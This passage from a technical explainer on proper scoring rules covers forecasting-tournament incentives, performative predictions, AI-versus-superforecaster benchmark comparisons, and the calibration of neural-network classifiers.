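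McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, built a strictly proper score that avoids such failures for any finite set of answers and any measure of distance between them. It is a weighted sum of log scores, one for each partition formed by merging two answers into a single cell, with more weight on pairs that are close together. If one answer in a merged pair is true, a forecaster gets credit for her probability on the other, so she gains most from probability on answers close to the truth. With weights of 1/(1 + distance), Rosa scores 1.329 and Sam 1.422, and in the five-band example the first forecast now beats the second by 0.153. Like the log score, this score has no upper limit, and McCutcheon left open whether a bounded one could do the same.

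Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, start from the ranked probability score instead. They represent the possible answers as points in a network with links between neighbours. For example, an epidemic may have started in any of several linked towns, and naming the town next door is a smaller mistake than naming one across the country. Researchers commonly score such forecasts by counting the links between the town rated most likely and the true one, but Hilfiker and colleagues show that this score is improper. Their *Resistance score* keeps the two terms of the ranked probability score, the average distance to the truth minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. It defines the distance between two points as the electrical resistance there would be between them if every link were a resistor. When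 the points form a line, this gives the ranked probability score, and when every point is linked to every other, it gives the Brier score, apart from scale.

The same formula explains why Nora and Theo changed places. If all four joint outcomes are equally far apart, it gives half the joint Brier score, and Nora wins. If the distance is the number of cities on which two outcomes disagree, "Tokyo only" is closer to "rain in both" than "neither" is. The formula then gives the Brier score for the two city questions, and Theo wins with 0.484 to Nora's 0.500. This distance makes the rule proper but not strictly proper for the joint forecast, as in the example of the two villages. If the distance is instead the resistance between outcomes on a square, where each outcome is linked to the two that differ from it in one city, the rule is strictly proper, and Theo's penalty is about 6% higher than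 Nora's.

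## A forecasting tournament: when a proper score stops rewarding honesty

Forecasting platforms put questions like the one about the river to hundreds or thousands of people, then rank the contestants and sometimes pay them. Under a proper scoring rule, a contestant who wants only a good expected score on each question does best by reporting honestly. But misreporting can serve her better if she wants to come first, keep a high average or bring about the outcome she forecast.

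### One question on two platforms

Suppose a platform asks how many times a central bank will cut interest rates this year. The options are none, one, two, and three or more. Ana reports (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), Ben (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and Cleo (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2). The bank cuts rates twice.

Metaculus reverses the sign of the log score, so higher is better, and rescales it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two versions. The *Baseline score* compares a forecaster with someone who gives each of the N options the same probability:

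100 × (ln pₖ − ln(1/N)) / ln N.

The *Peer score* compares her with everyone else who answered:

100 × (ln pₖ − the others' average ln pₖ).

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score over all the options. If the options are ordered, as they are here, it instead uses twice the ranked probability score, divided by the number of marks between options.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.916 | 1.609 | 0.693 |
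| Metaculus Baseline (higher is better) | +33.9 | −16.1 | +50.0 |
| Metaculus Peer (higher is better) | +23.5 | −80.5 | +57.0 |
| Good Judgment Open, unordered (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Good Judgment Open, ordered (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.293 | 0.093 |

The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

None of these formulas is summed binary cross-entropy, but it appears if a platform asks about the four options as separate yes-or-no questions. Each question has its own Baseline score, measured against a report of 50%, and the four scores add up to 400 minus 144 times the summed binary cross-entropy. Ana's total is +169. Someone who knows nothing and reports 25% for each option still gets +75, because the baseline of 50% on each of four exclusive options is a poor forecast.

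Both platforms also average scores over time. Suppose the question is open for ten days. Ana waits two days, makes the forecast above, and changes it to (0.05, 0.15, 0.7, 0.1) for the last three days. Metaculus counts the two empty days as zero, so her Baseline score is +39.2. Good Judgment Open averages her ordered score over the eight days she had a forecast, which gives 0.101. For its leaderboard it subtracts the crowd's median score and multiplies by the share of days she covered. If the median was 0.140 throughout, her result is −0.03, slightly better than the crowd.

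Averaging over time can make a proper score improper when a question may close early. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Their honest forecasts are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the average stops when the answer is known, these forecasts have an expected Baseline score of +36, but forecasting 99% in the first week raises it to +68. The expected score rises because the first week's forecast makes up the entire average if they lose the job that week.

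Metaculus therefore keeps averaging until the planned closing date and scores the remaining time as zero. Forecasting honestly then earns +56, while the trick earns +48. However, a forecaster who correctly says 99% gets only +2 if the event happens in the first week. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proved that the rule Good Judgment Open used at the time was also improper, and that a forecaster could gain by greatly overstating a probability.

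### A prize for first place

Suppose 100 people enter a contest with five independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 80%. The entrant with the best total log score wins the whole prize. If everyone reports 80%, they tie, and each can expect 1% of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 99.9% on every question, she wins outright whenever all five events happen, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Her expected log score per question worsens from 0.500 to 1.382, but her expected share of the prize rises from 1% to about 33%.

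One remedy is to let the scores set each contestant's *chance* of winning. With n contestants and penalties between 0 and 1, let the chance be

(1/n) × (1 + the others' average penalty − her own penalty).

The chances add up to 1, and each contestant maximises hers by minimising her expected penalty. If the penalty is the average Brier score, with one squared error per question, exaggerating in this way lowers her chance from 1% to 0.96%. But even someone who foresaw all five outcomes would have a chance of only about 1.16%, so the winner is chosen almost at random. The logarithmic score works in this scheme only if the organisers limit how close reports can get to 0 or 1, because its penalties otherwise have no upper bound.

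Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues studied such lotteries in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). They also proposed holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, this almost always picks the best forecaster. It guarantees honesty only if contestants don't treat the answer to one question as evidence about another.

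Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each contestant's total Peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring rewards more variable scores, which gives contestants some reason to exaggerate. Suppose a contestant believes 80%, as everyone else does, but reports 90%. Her Peer score is +11.8 if the event happens and −69.3 if it doesn't, an average loss of 4.4 points. If she earns M points on her other questions, exaggerating changes the expected square of her total by about 1,072 − 8.9M, which is positive only when M is below about 121. The winner of Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters had 5,442 points. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore negligible near the top of a long tournament, but real for someone in the middle of a short one.

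### Choosing which questions to answer

If a platform ranks people by their average penalty, an honest forecaster can improve her rank by skipping hard questions. Suppose she can answer one question about an event with a 95% chance and another about a coin toss. Answering both honestly gives her an expected average binary cross-entropy of 0.446. Answering only the easy one lowers this to 0.199.

The Peer score removes this advantage, because everyone says 50% on the coin toss and gets zero. But if contestants are ranked by their average Peer score, she still has a reason to skip a question when she averages +20 and expects only +5 on it. Metaculus ranks contestants by the sum, with zero for each unanswered question, so answering raises her expected total by 5. In its spring 2026 tournament, two AI forecasters had averages that would have put them in the top five, but they answered only 51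 and 137 of the 297 questions and finished 41st and 21st, respectively. Ranking by the sum partly rewards answering more questions, and people who expect a negative Peer score on a question are still better off skipping it.

A stricter approach is to fix the question set. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, requires an entrant to answer 95% of its questions and enters 50% for any that are missing. If the score is a single squared error per question, that default receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the outcome. An honest forecaster who believes the probability is q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25, so she can't expect to gain by leaving a question blank. The requirement mostly burdens human forecasters, who must spend hours on subjects they know little about.

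### Agreements and puppet accounts

A forecaster can also raise her relative score by adding worse forecasts to the competition. Suppose she and one rival both report the true probability, 80%, so their Peer scores are zero. She then opens eight more accounts and has each report 50%. Her expected Peer score rises to +17. Her rival's rises equally, but if she does this only on questions that the other leading contestants have skipped, she gains on all those contestants. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* calls this a Sybil attack.

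Real contestants can gain from a private agreement without anyone posting a deliberately bad forecast. Suppose one believes 60% and another 90%. If both report honestly, their log losses add up to 0.616 if the event happens and 3.219 if it doesn't. If they average their log-odds and both report 78.6%, the totals are 0.481 and 3.084. The agreement lowers their combined loss by 0.135 either way.

Chun and Shachter proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2011) that forecasters with different beliefs can always gain by coordinating their reports under strictly proper rules. Two such contestants are like one person who gives the same event two different probabilities. By the theorem about incoherent reports, there must be a single probability that would lower their total penalty in every outcome if both reported it.

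With eight other contestants, the pair gains a total of 12 Peer points and each of the others loses 1.5. The organisers also no longer learn that two of their forecasters disagreed.

Scoring everyone against a fixed baseline makes the puppet accounts useless, but it removes the Peer score's correction for difficulty. It also doesn't stop the agreement, because the pair's log scores improve by 0.135 whatever the others do. If the organisers pay by log score, they now pay for that improvement themselves. Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a question, which makes copying harder but doesn't stop friends from talking. Checking identities works against puppet accounts, but forecasters lose their anonymity. I know of no easy way to stop friends from talking, and organisers would hardly want to if each friend knows something the other doesn't.

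### When the forecast changes the outcome

Every proof of propriety so far has assumed that the true probability q does not depend on the forecaster's report p. Suppose instead that p is her probability that a bank will fail, and that depositors read it and withdraw their money if it alarms them. Let the true probability of failure be q = 0.1 + 0.5p. If she reports 20%, the true probability is also 20%. A report that equals the probability it produces is called a *fixed point*.

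If she reports 20%, her expected binary cross-entropy is 0.500. She can lower it to 0.419 by reporting 5.4%, although the chance of failure is then 12.7%. Under the Brier score with one squared term, her expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.3p, where p is her report, so she does best by reporting zero, even though the chance of failure would still be 10%.

To see why, write f(p) for the chance that follows from report p. The slope of the expected binary cross-entropy becomes

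(p − f(p))/(p(1 − p)) − f′(p) ln(p/(1 − p)).

The familiar first term vanishes at a fixed point. The second remains unless the forecast has no influence there or p is one half. A tiny misstatement barely reduces accuracy, because the penalty curve is flat at its lowest point, but it makes the outcome slightly more certain and so easier to forecast.

Here the incentive happens to help the bank. If the bank is weaker and fails with probability 0.4 + 0.5p, the fixed point is 80%, but the forecaster's best report is 94.6%, which raises the chance of failure to 87.3%.

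*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. In the paper's simulations, the error was often larger than 5–10%. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, some proper scoring rule brings the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes. The paper proves that this is impossible for three or more outcomes.

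One remedy for two outcomes is a scoring rule that gives decisions with threshold c the weight keᵏᶜ and makes the penalty smaller by eᵏᵖ if the bank fails than if it survives. Adding an amount that depends only on the outcome is harmless when the forecaster can't influence the outcome, but it matters when she can. For the first bank, her best report under this rule exceeds the true chance by 0.5/k, so with k = 50 she says 22% when the chance is 21%. But the rule then gives thresholds near 1 about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight of thresholds near 0, which would make it useless for almost anything else.

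A forecaster who ignores her own influence can reach the fixed point by trial and error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies this process. If she starts at 10% and always reports the failure rate that followed her last report, her next reports are 15% and 17.5%, and they approach 20%. The reports converge if her influence is weak enough, but this takes a long series of similar banks. The same process would lead her to 80% for the weaker bank, which is accurate but doesn't help the depositors.

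The other approach, proposed in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017), is to score a forecast only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads it. The forecaster's best report is then 10%, the true chance when the forecast goes unread. But the chance rises to 15% when depositors read the forecast, so the people who use it get the wrong number.

### AI systems and superforecasters

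ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Each round has 500 questions, half taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and half generated from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for Cassi's system). On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

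The scores need some unpacking, because the humans and the machines answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the calculation for market questions as of 11 August 2026. Thirty-nine superforecasters had forecast once, in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had been resolved. Their average Brier score was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market price on the same questions. The difference, −0.0173, is their score adjusted for difficulty. The benchmark then adds the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, 0.0769, and converts the total of 0.0596 to a *Brier Index*:

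100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

Cassi's index was 76.6. A perfect forecaster would have 100 before the adjustment for difficulty, and someone who always says 50% would have 50.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the index and called it strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it amounts to absolute error, which isn't proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. The square root leaves the ranking unchanged, and it hardly matters over hundreds of questions because one answer barely moves the average.

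The adjustment also lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The newer questions were harder, which raised the amount added back, so only indexes from the same date are comparable.

Forecasters on ForecastBench could also see a market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculates that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it would have scored higher. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and after correcting for the number of tests, none was significantly better, including those from the superforecasters and Cassi. These two are close to each other, but the market questions give only weak evidence that either adds much to a market price.

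Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human scores from a single round in 2024. The complaint is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A series of Metaculus tournaments avoids the problem by giving AI systems and ten professional forecasters the same new questions, which also removes the need to adjust for difficulty.

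Wilson (2026) reported the latest outcome on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' combined forecast beat that of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). On the Peer scale, this lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 0.3% more probability, in relative terms. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, or 22% more probability, and 1.25 points in spring 2026 on 99 shared questions (95% confidence interval −2.37 to 4.87).

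Four of the ten human professionals finished above every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Even a combined forecast from all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Most of these questions are about whether something will happen or how large some number will be. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI systems at least as good as the best humans on such questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the open problems, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. That forecast requires the probability of a crash if the Democrats win and the probability if they lose. No scoring rule can grade both, because only one of those election results will happen.

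## Image classifiers: from the loss to calibrated outputs

People in a tournament learn the scoring rule and then decide what to report, whereas training determines an image classifier's outputs. A computer scores the classifier's output on a labelled photograph, slightly changes the classifier's internal numbers (its *weights*) to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over thousands or millions of photographs. Strict propriety still determines which outputs have the lowest expected loss, but it doesn't ensure that training produces them.

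### Softmax and sigmoids

A neural network that sorts photographs into K classes first computes K scores, z₁ to z_K, called *logits*. These can be any real numbers, and there are two common ways to turn them into probabilities.

The *softmax* function divides each exponential by their total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Its outputs always add up to 1, and engineers usually train it with the log score. The *sigmoid* function treats each class separately:

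pₖ = 1/(1 + exp(−zₖ)).

Here each logit is the log-odds of its own class, the outputs can sum to any value between 0 and K, and the matching loss is summed binary cross-entropy.

To change the weights, the computer needs the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. For the softmax, the log score when class c is correct is

ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_c.

The slope of the logarithm with respect to zₖ is pₖ. The last term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. For a sigmoid, the binary cross-entropy of class k is ln(1 + exp(zₖ)) − yₖzₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and its slope is pₖ − yₖ. In both methods, the slope is therefore the reported probability minus the outcome, but the methods compute that probability differently. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, and the photograph shows a cat.

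| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax report | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Slope of the log score | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Sigmoid report | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 2.112 |
| Slope of summed binary cross-entropy | −0.119 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 1.112 |

Training moves each logit against its slope. The softmax slopes sum to zero because the reports and the outcomes each sum to 1. The sigmoid slopes sum to the total of the reports minus 1, so here training mostly pushes the logits down, towards coherence.

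Binary cross-entropy has slope p − y with respect to the logit because a factor of p(1 − p) cancels. The loss has slope (p − y)/(p(1 − p)) with respect to the report p, and the sigmoid has slope p(1 − p) with respect to the logit. Under squared error nothing cancels, and the slope is 2(p − y)p(1 − p). If a cat photograph gets a cat report of 0.01, the slope is −0.99 under binary cross-entropy and about −0.02 under squared error, so training with squared error would correct the mistake very slowly.

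Engineers normally use a softmax when every photograph belongs to exactly one class. They use sigmoids when the classes don't form a partition, because a photograph can show both a cat and a dog, or none of the listed animals, in which case every reported probability should be low. Sigmoids also work for a partition, since summed binary cross-entropy is strictly proper there too. But the network then has to learn from the data that its reported probabilities should add up to 1, and dividing them by their total afterwards can increase the loss.

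### Restricted models

The proofs of strict propriety take one event at a time and compare every possible report on it. A network's reports on different photographs all depend on the same weights, so they can't be set independently. The proofs also use the true probabilities, but a training set usually contains each photograph once, with a single label. Minimizing a strictly proper loss therefore guarantees true probabilities only for an unrestricted model with unlimited data.

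Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* how a restriction can spoil calibration even with unlimited data. In their example, two classes are equally common, and the classifier sees a single number x. In the first class x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in the second from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

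Logistic regression passes a linear function of x through a sigmoid. The best fit under binary cross-entropy is about 1/(1 + exp(−1.45x)). At x = 0.9 it gives the second class a probability of 79%, when the true probability is 50%, and at x = 1.1 it gives 83%, when the true probability is 100%. Its average loss is 0.424, compared with 0.347 for the true probabilities. Predicting 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss of 0.693.

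At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero, so report minus outcome averages zero, and so does that difference multiplied by x. The average report therefore equals the average outcome, but the report at a particular x can still be wrong. Błasiok and colleagues use the example to dispute the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, which said that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises this loss.

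### The overconfident networks of 2017

Large neural networks are flexible enough that the model's functional form matters less, but they have trouble with finite data. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that the small networks of the time were typically well calibrated on binary classification tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true of the much larger networks that replaced them.

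"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports the *expected calibration error* of several classifiers. To compute it, one sorts the images into 15 bins by the classifier's *confidence*, which is the highest probability it gives to any class for that image. One then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by the number of images in it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had a calibration error of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had a calibration error of 16.5%, mostly from overconfidence. Errors of 4% to 10% were typical across the paper's image and text datasets.

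Guo and colleagues suggest how training can make a network overconfident. Once a network ranks the correct class first on every training photograph, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers every training penalty, so training can keep reducing the loss by raising confidence. Some of the network's confident answers on new photographs are wrong. In one run on CIFAR-100, the log score on test photographs got worse late in training while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks were less well calibrated, as were networks trained with weaker penalties on large weights, although Guo and colleagues don't claim to have established causes.

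*Temperature scaling* corrects the miscalibration by dividing all the logits by one number T, chosen to minimise the log score on photographs kept out of training. With T = 2, a report of (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) becomes (0.69, 0.21, 0.10). The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Large networks are not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the comparison on newer families of models. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the results showed that a model's structure mattered more than its size, and that recent models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (small filters that slide across the picture).

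Błasiok and colleagues suggest that larger training sets explain the change. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so reducing the training loss was very different from reducing the loss on new photographs. Newer models train on such large datasets that the two nearly coincide. This fits the mechanism that Guo and colleagues described, but Błasiok and colleagues compare two generations of models rather than running an experiment that varies only the amount of data.

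### When no smooth adjustment helps

A forecaster is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of her reports lowers her expected loss. This condition is too strict for classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.499 on every dog photograph and 0.501 on every cat photograph, and the two are equally common. Relabelling those reports as 0 and 1 would reduce the loss to zero, and the average gap between the reported probability and the actual frequency of cats is about 0.5. Yet the classifier would be perfectly calibrated if every report moved by 0.001, to 0.5.

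Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth adjustments. An adjustment replaces each report v with v + η(v), where η(v) can't change faster than v itself. The *post-processing gap* G is the most that any such adjustment can lower the expected loss. The *smooth calibration error* s is the largest average value of (y − v)η(v) over all functions η that obey the same limit and stay between −1 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier. For squared error, the theorem is

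s² ≤ G ≤ 2s.

So a classifier is nearly calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. In the example, s is about 0.0005 and G is about 0.001.

To prove this, let A be the average of (y − v)η(v) for some permitted η. Adding βη(v) to every report changes the expected squared error by −2βA plus β² times the average of η². The average of η² is at most 1, so choosing β = A lowers the loss by at least A². If an adjusted report falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearer end can only lower the loss. In the other direction, adding η lowers the loss by 2A minus the average of η², which is at most 2A.

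For binary cross-entropy, the adjustment has to apply to the logits. Otherwise the gap G can be arbitrarily larger than the calibration error, because a predicted probability near 0 can have an enormous penalty. If an adjustment may change a logit by at most 4, and the change can't vary faster than the logit, then 2s² ≤ G ≤ 4s, where s is a version of the smooth calibration error that is defined on logits and is never smaller than the ordinary one. For example, if no such adjustment would lower the average binary cross-entropy by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

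The theorem explains how a network can be calibrated while its loss is still far above the minimum. A network with a few more layers could smoothly adjust its own outputs, so a network trained until no easy improvement remains should be nearly calibrated. Logistic regression can't make such adjustments, so it fails on the example with overlapping classes.

Błasiok and colleagues believe that training reaches this point, but they describe this belief as a heuristic. They prove it for an idealised kind of training that minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. The smooth calibration error is then at most √λ, provided that every adjusted version of the model is also available and is at most one unit more complex. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a guarantee for a more familiar method, training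 with a penalty on the squared size of the model.

These results are for yes-or-no labels. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for many classes, in which the permitted adjustments depend on the kind of calibration one wants.

### Three kinds of calibration

With more than two classes, "calibrated" has at least three meanings. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them because researchers often confuse them.

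*Top-label calibration* concerns only the highest probability. Among photographs whose highest probability is 80%, that class should be correct 80% of the time. Expected calibration error, as Guo and colleagues used it, measures only this. Suppose a classifier labels equally many photographs "cat" and "dog", all with 80% confidence. It can be top-label calibrated on these photographs even if 70% of the "cat" labels and 90% of the "dog" labels are correct.

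*Cell-wise calibration* is checked for each class separately. Among all photographs for which the classifier reports a 30% probability of fox, including those where fox is not the top class, 30% should show foxes. *Full calibration* requires that among photographs with the same whole vector of probabilities, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, 60% show cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes. Full calibration implies the other two kinds.

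Cell-wise calibration doesn't imply top-label calibration. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a classifier reports (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for ten items and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another ten. The top class is correct for four of the first ten and three of the second, so accuracy is 35% at 40% confidence. The classifier is still cell-wise calibrated because it reports (0.4, 0.6, 0) for ten other items, five of which belong to the first class. That class therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 items where it was given 0.4, or 40%.

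A classifier can pass both of these tests even if every probability vector it outputs is wrong. Suppose it outputs each of the six orderings of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) equally often.

| Report (cat, dog, fox) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
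| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) |

When the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.6, the true frequency is 0.7 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so it averages 0.6. Every other probability it gives, for any class, also equals the average true frequency. The top class always has a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time.

These errors could matter to a farmer whose camera shuts the henhouse when the chance of a fox is above 0.35. The reports (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) both give a fox a chance of 0.3, but the true chance is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The farmer would do better to shut the henhouse in the first case, but checking the fox reports alone would not reveal this.

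### How the summed loss registers the error

The classifier's average summed binary cross-entropy is 1.609. Reporting the true frequencies in the table would reduce it to 1.564, so the errors add 0.045. Under the log score, they add 0.025.

How much of the loss counts as miscalibration depends on how we group the photographs. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, uses the miscalibration term from the familiar split of a proper score into miscalibration and refinement to define a *proper calibration error*. If the score is the one-vs-rest risk, which scores each class against all the others, this is the cell-wise calibration error. Let rₖ be the frequency of class k among photographs with the same report pₖ for that class. The class's expected binary cross-entropy then splits, as it did for rain, into the average divergence D(rₖ, pₖ) and the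 average entropy H(rₖ). The cell-wise calibration error is the sum of the average divergences over the classes.

*Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko, 2026) uses the same class-by-class split. Under squared error, the cell-wise error is the sum of (rₖ − pₖ)² over the classes, averaged over photographs.

For the six orderings, every rₖ equals pₖ, so the cell-wise error is zero and the whole 1.609 counts as refinement. If we instead take frequencies among photographs with the same complete vector, 0.045 of the loss is miscalibration and 1.564 is refinement. Summed binary cross-entropy includes the loss from this miscalibration, but splitting it class by class attributes that 0.045 to missing information, even though the information is available in the reports on the other two classes.

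Therefore, no correction fitted to one class at a time can detect the error. When the reported probability of cat is 0.6, cats occur with frequency 0.6, so a correction based only on that report changes nothing. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, and neither does *vector scaling*, which multiplies each class's logit by a number specific to that class and adds another. At the best setting of these numbers, the difference between report and outcome, multiplied by the logit, must average zero for each class, and cell-wise calibration already ensures that.

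*Matrix scaling* lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones, and it can remove most of the extra loss. Suppose we use the logarithms of the reports as logits, then add 0.17 × (dog − fox) to the cat logit, 0.17 × (fox − cat) to the dog logit, and 0.17 × (cat − dog) to the fox logit. The report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.68, 0.21, 0.11), and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) becomes (0.50, 0.09, 0.41). The extra summed loss falls from 0.045 to 0.001.

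### Comparing corrections

Matrix scaling fits K² + K parameters for K classes, which is 12 for three classes but 10,100 for a hundred. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images for fitting it on CIFAR-100, and it raised the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 25.5%. The choice of correction therefore depends partly on how much can be learned from a small sample.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of corrections in 1,791 experiments, each pairing a model with a dataset. Most of the datasets were tabular, and the rest were images. They fitted each correction on one set of examples and tested it on another, using only the model's probabilities as input.

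The fall in the Brier score measured how well each correction worked. Relabelling can't add information, so any fall must come from better calibration, and any information a correction discards counts against it. Expected calibration error doesn't penalise lost information, so reporting the overall class frequencies every time would score almost perfectly. In 832 binary experiments with classical models, replacing each reported probability with the observed frequency in its bin, using ten equally full bins, reduced expected calibration error more than any other method but gave the worst Brier score.

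The table gives average results for the image datasets with several classes. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, appears separately, and negative falls are increases.

| Correction | Fall in Brier score, 20 image experiments | Change in accuracy (points) | Fall in Brier score, 8 ImageNet experiments | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | +0.8 | too slow | – |
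| Vector scaling | 0.048 | +0.6 | 0.000 | −0.1 |
| Logistic curve for each class | 0.045 | +0.4 | 0.001 | −0.2 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 0.042 | +0.2 | −0.015 | −1.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Ten equally full bins for each class | −0.051 | −10.9 | −0.651 | −73.7 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −4.4 | too slow | – |

*Structured matrix scaling* has as many parameters as matrix scaling, but penalises large ones by an amount that depends on the number of classes and the sample size. On the 20 image experiments, it beat about 95% of rival methods on average, while the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20%. The differences among the top few methods in the table are small compared with their margins of error (about 0.017), but structured matrix scaling also had the best average rank over all the multi-class experiments outside ImageNet.

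The binning method collapses on ImageNet because it corrects each class separately. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that 25,000 ImageNet photographs include only 25 of any one class. If we sort them into ten equal bins by the classifier's reported probability for "goldfish", the top bin holds 2,500 photographs and at most 25 goldfish. Binning therefore lowers a report of 95% to at most 1%, and it does the same for every other class whose report falls in that class's top bin. Dividing the corrected probabilities by their total can't restore the ranking of classes that was lost.

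Correcting classes one at a time works well when there are few of them. The best class-by-class method beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on datasets with three classes, but it lost this advantage when Berta and colleagues included datasets with more classes. So errors like those in the six orderings are either small in practice or too hard to learn from the available samples.

Many models needed little correction. In 84 multi-class experiments with recent models for tabular data, the best method lowered the Brier score by only 0.0003. The gains on images were much larger, but those experiments include many older convolutional networks like those Guo and colleagues studied. The size of the effect also depends on the scoring rule. On ImageNet, isotonic regression raised the Brier score by only 0.015 but the log score by 4.6, because isotonic regression can give a class a probability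 of zero.

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* proposes a method for cases where only the confidence in the classifier's top answer is needed. It replaces the multiclass calibration problem with a single binary one, predicting whether the top answer is correct. Binary cross-entropy is then the natural loss for fitting the calibration correction. If the top answer is wrong, this loss penalises the confidence directly, whereas the log score uses the probability of the correct class and lowers the confidence only through the softmax. The paper reports that this reformulation significantly improved temperature scaling and several other corrections.

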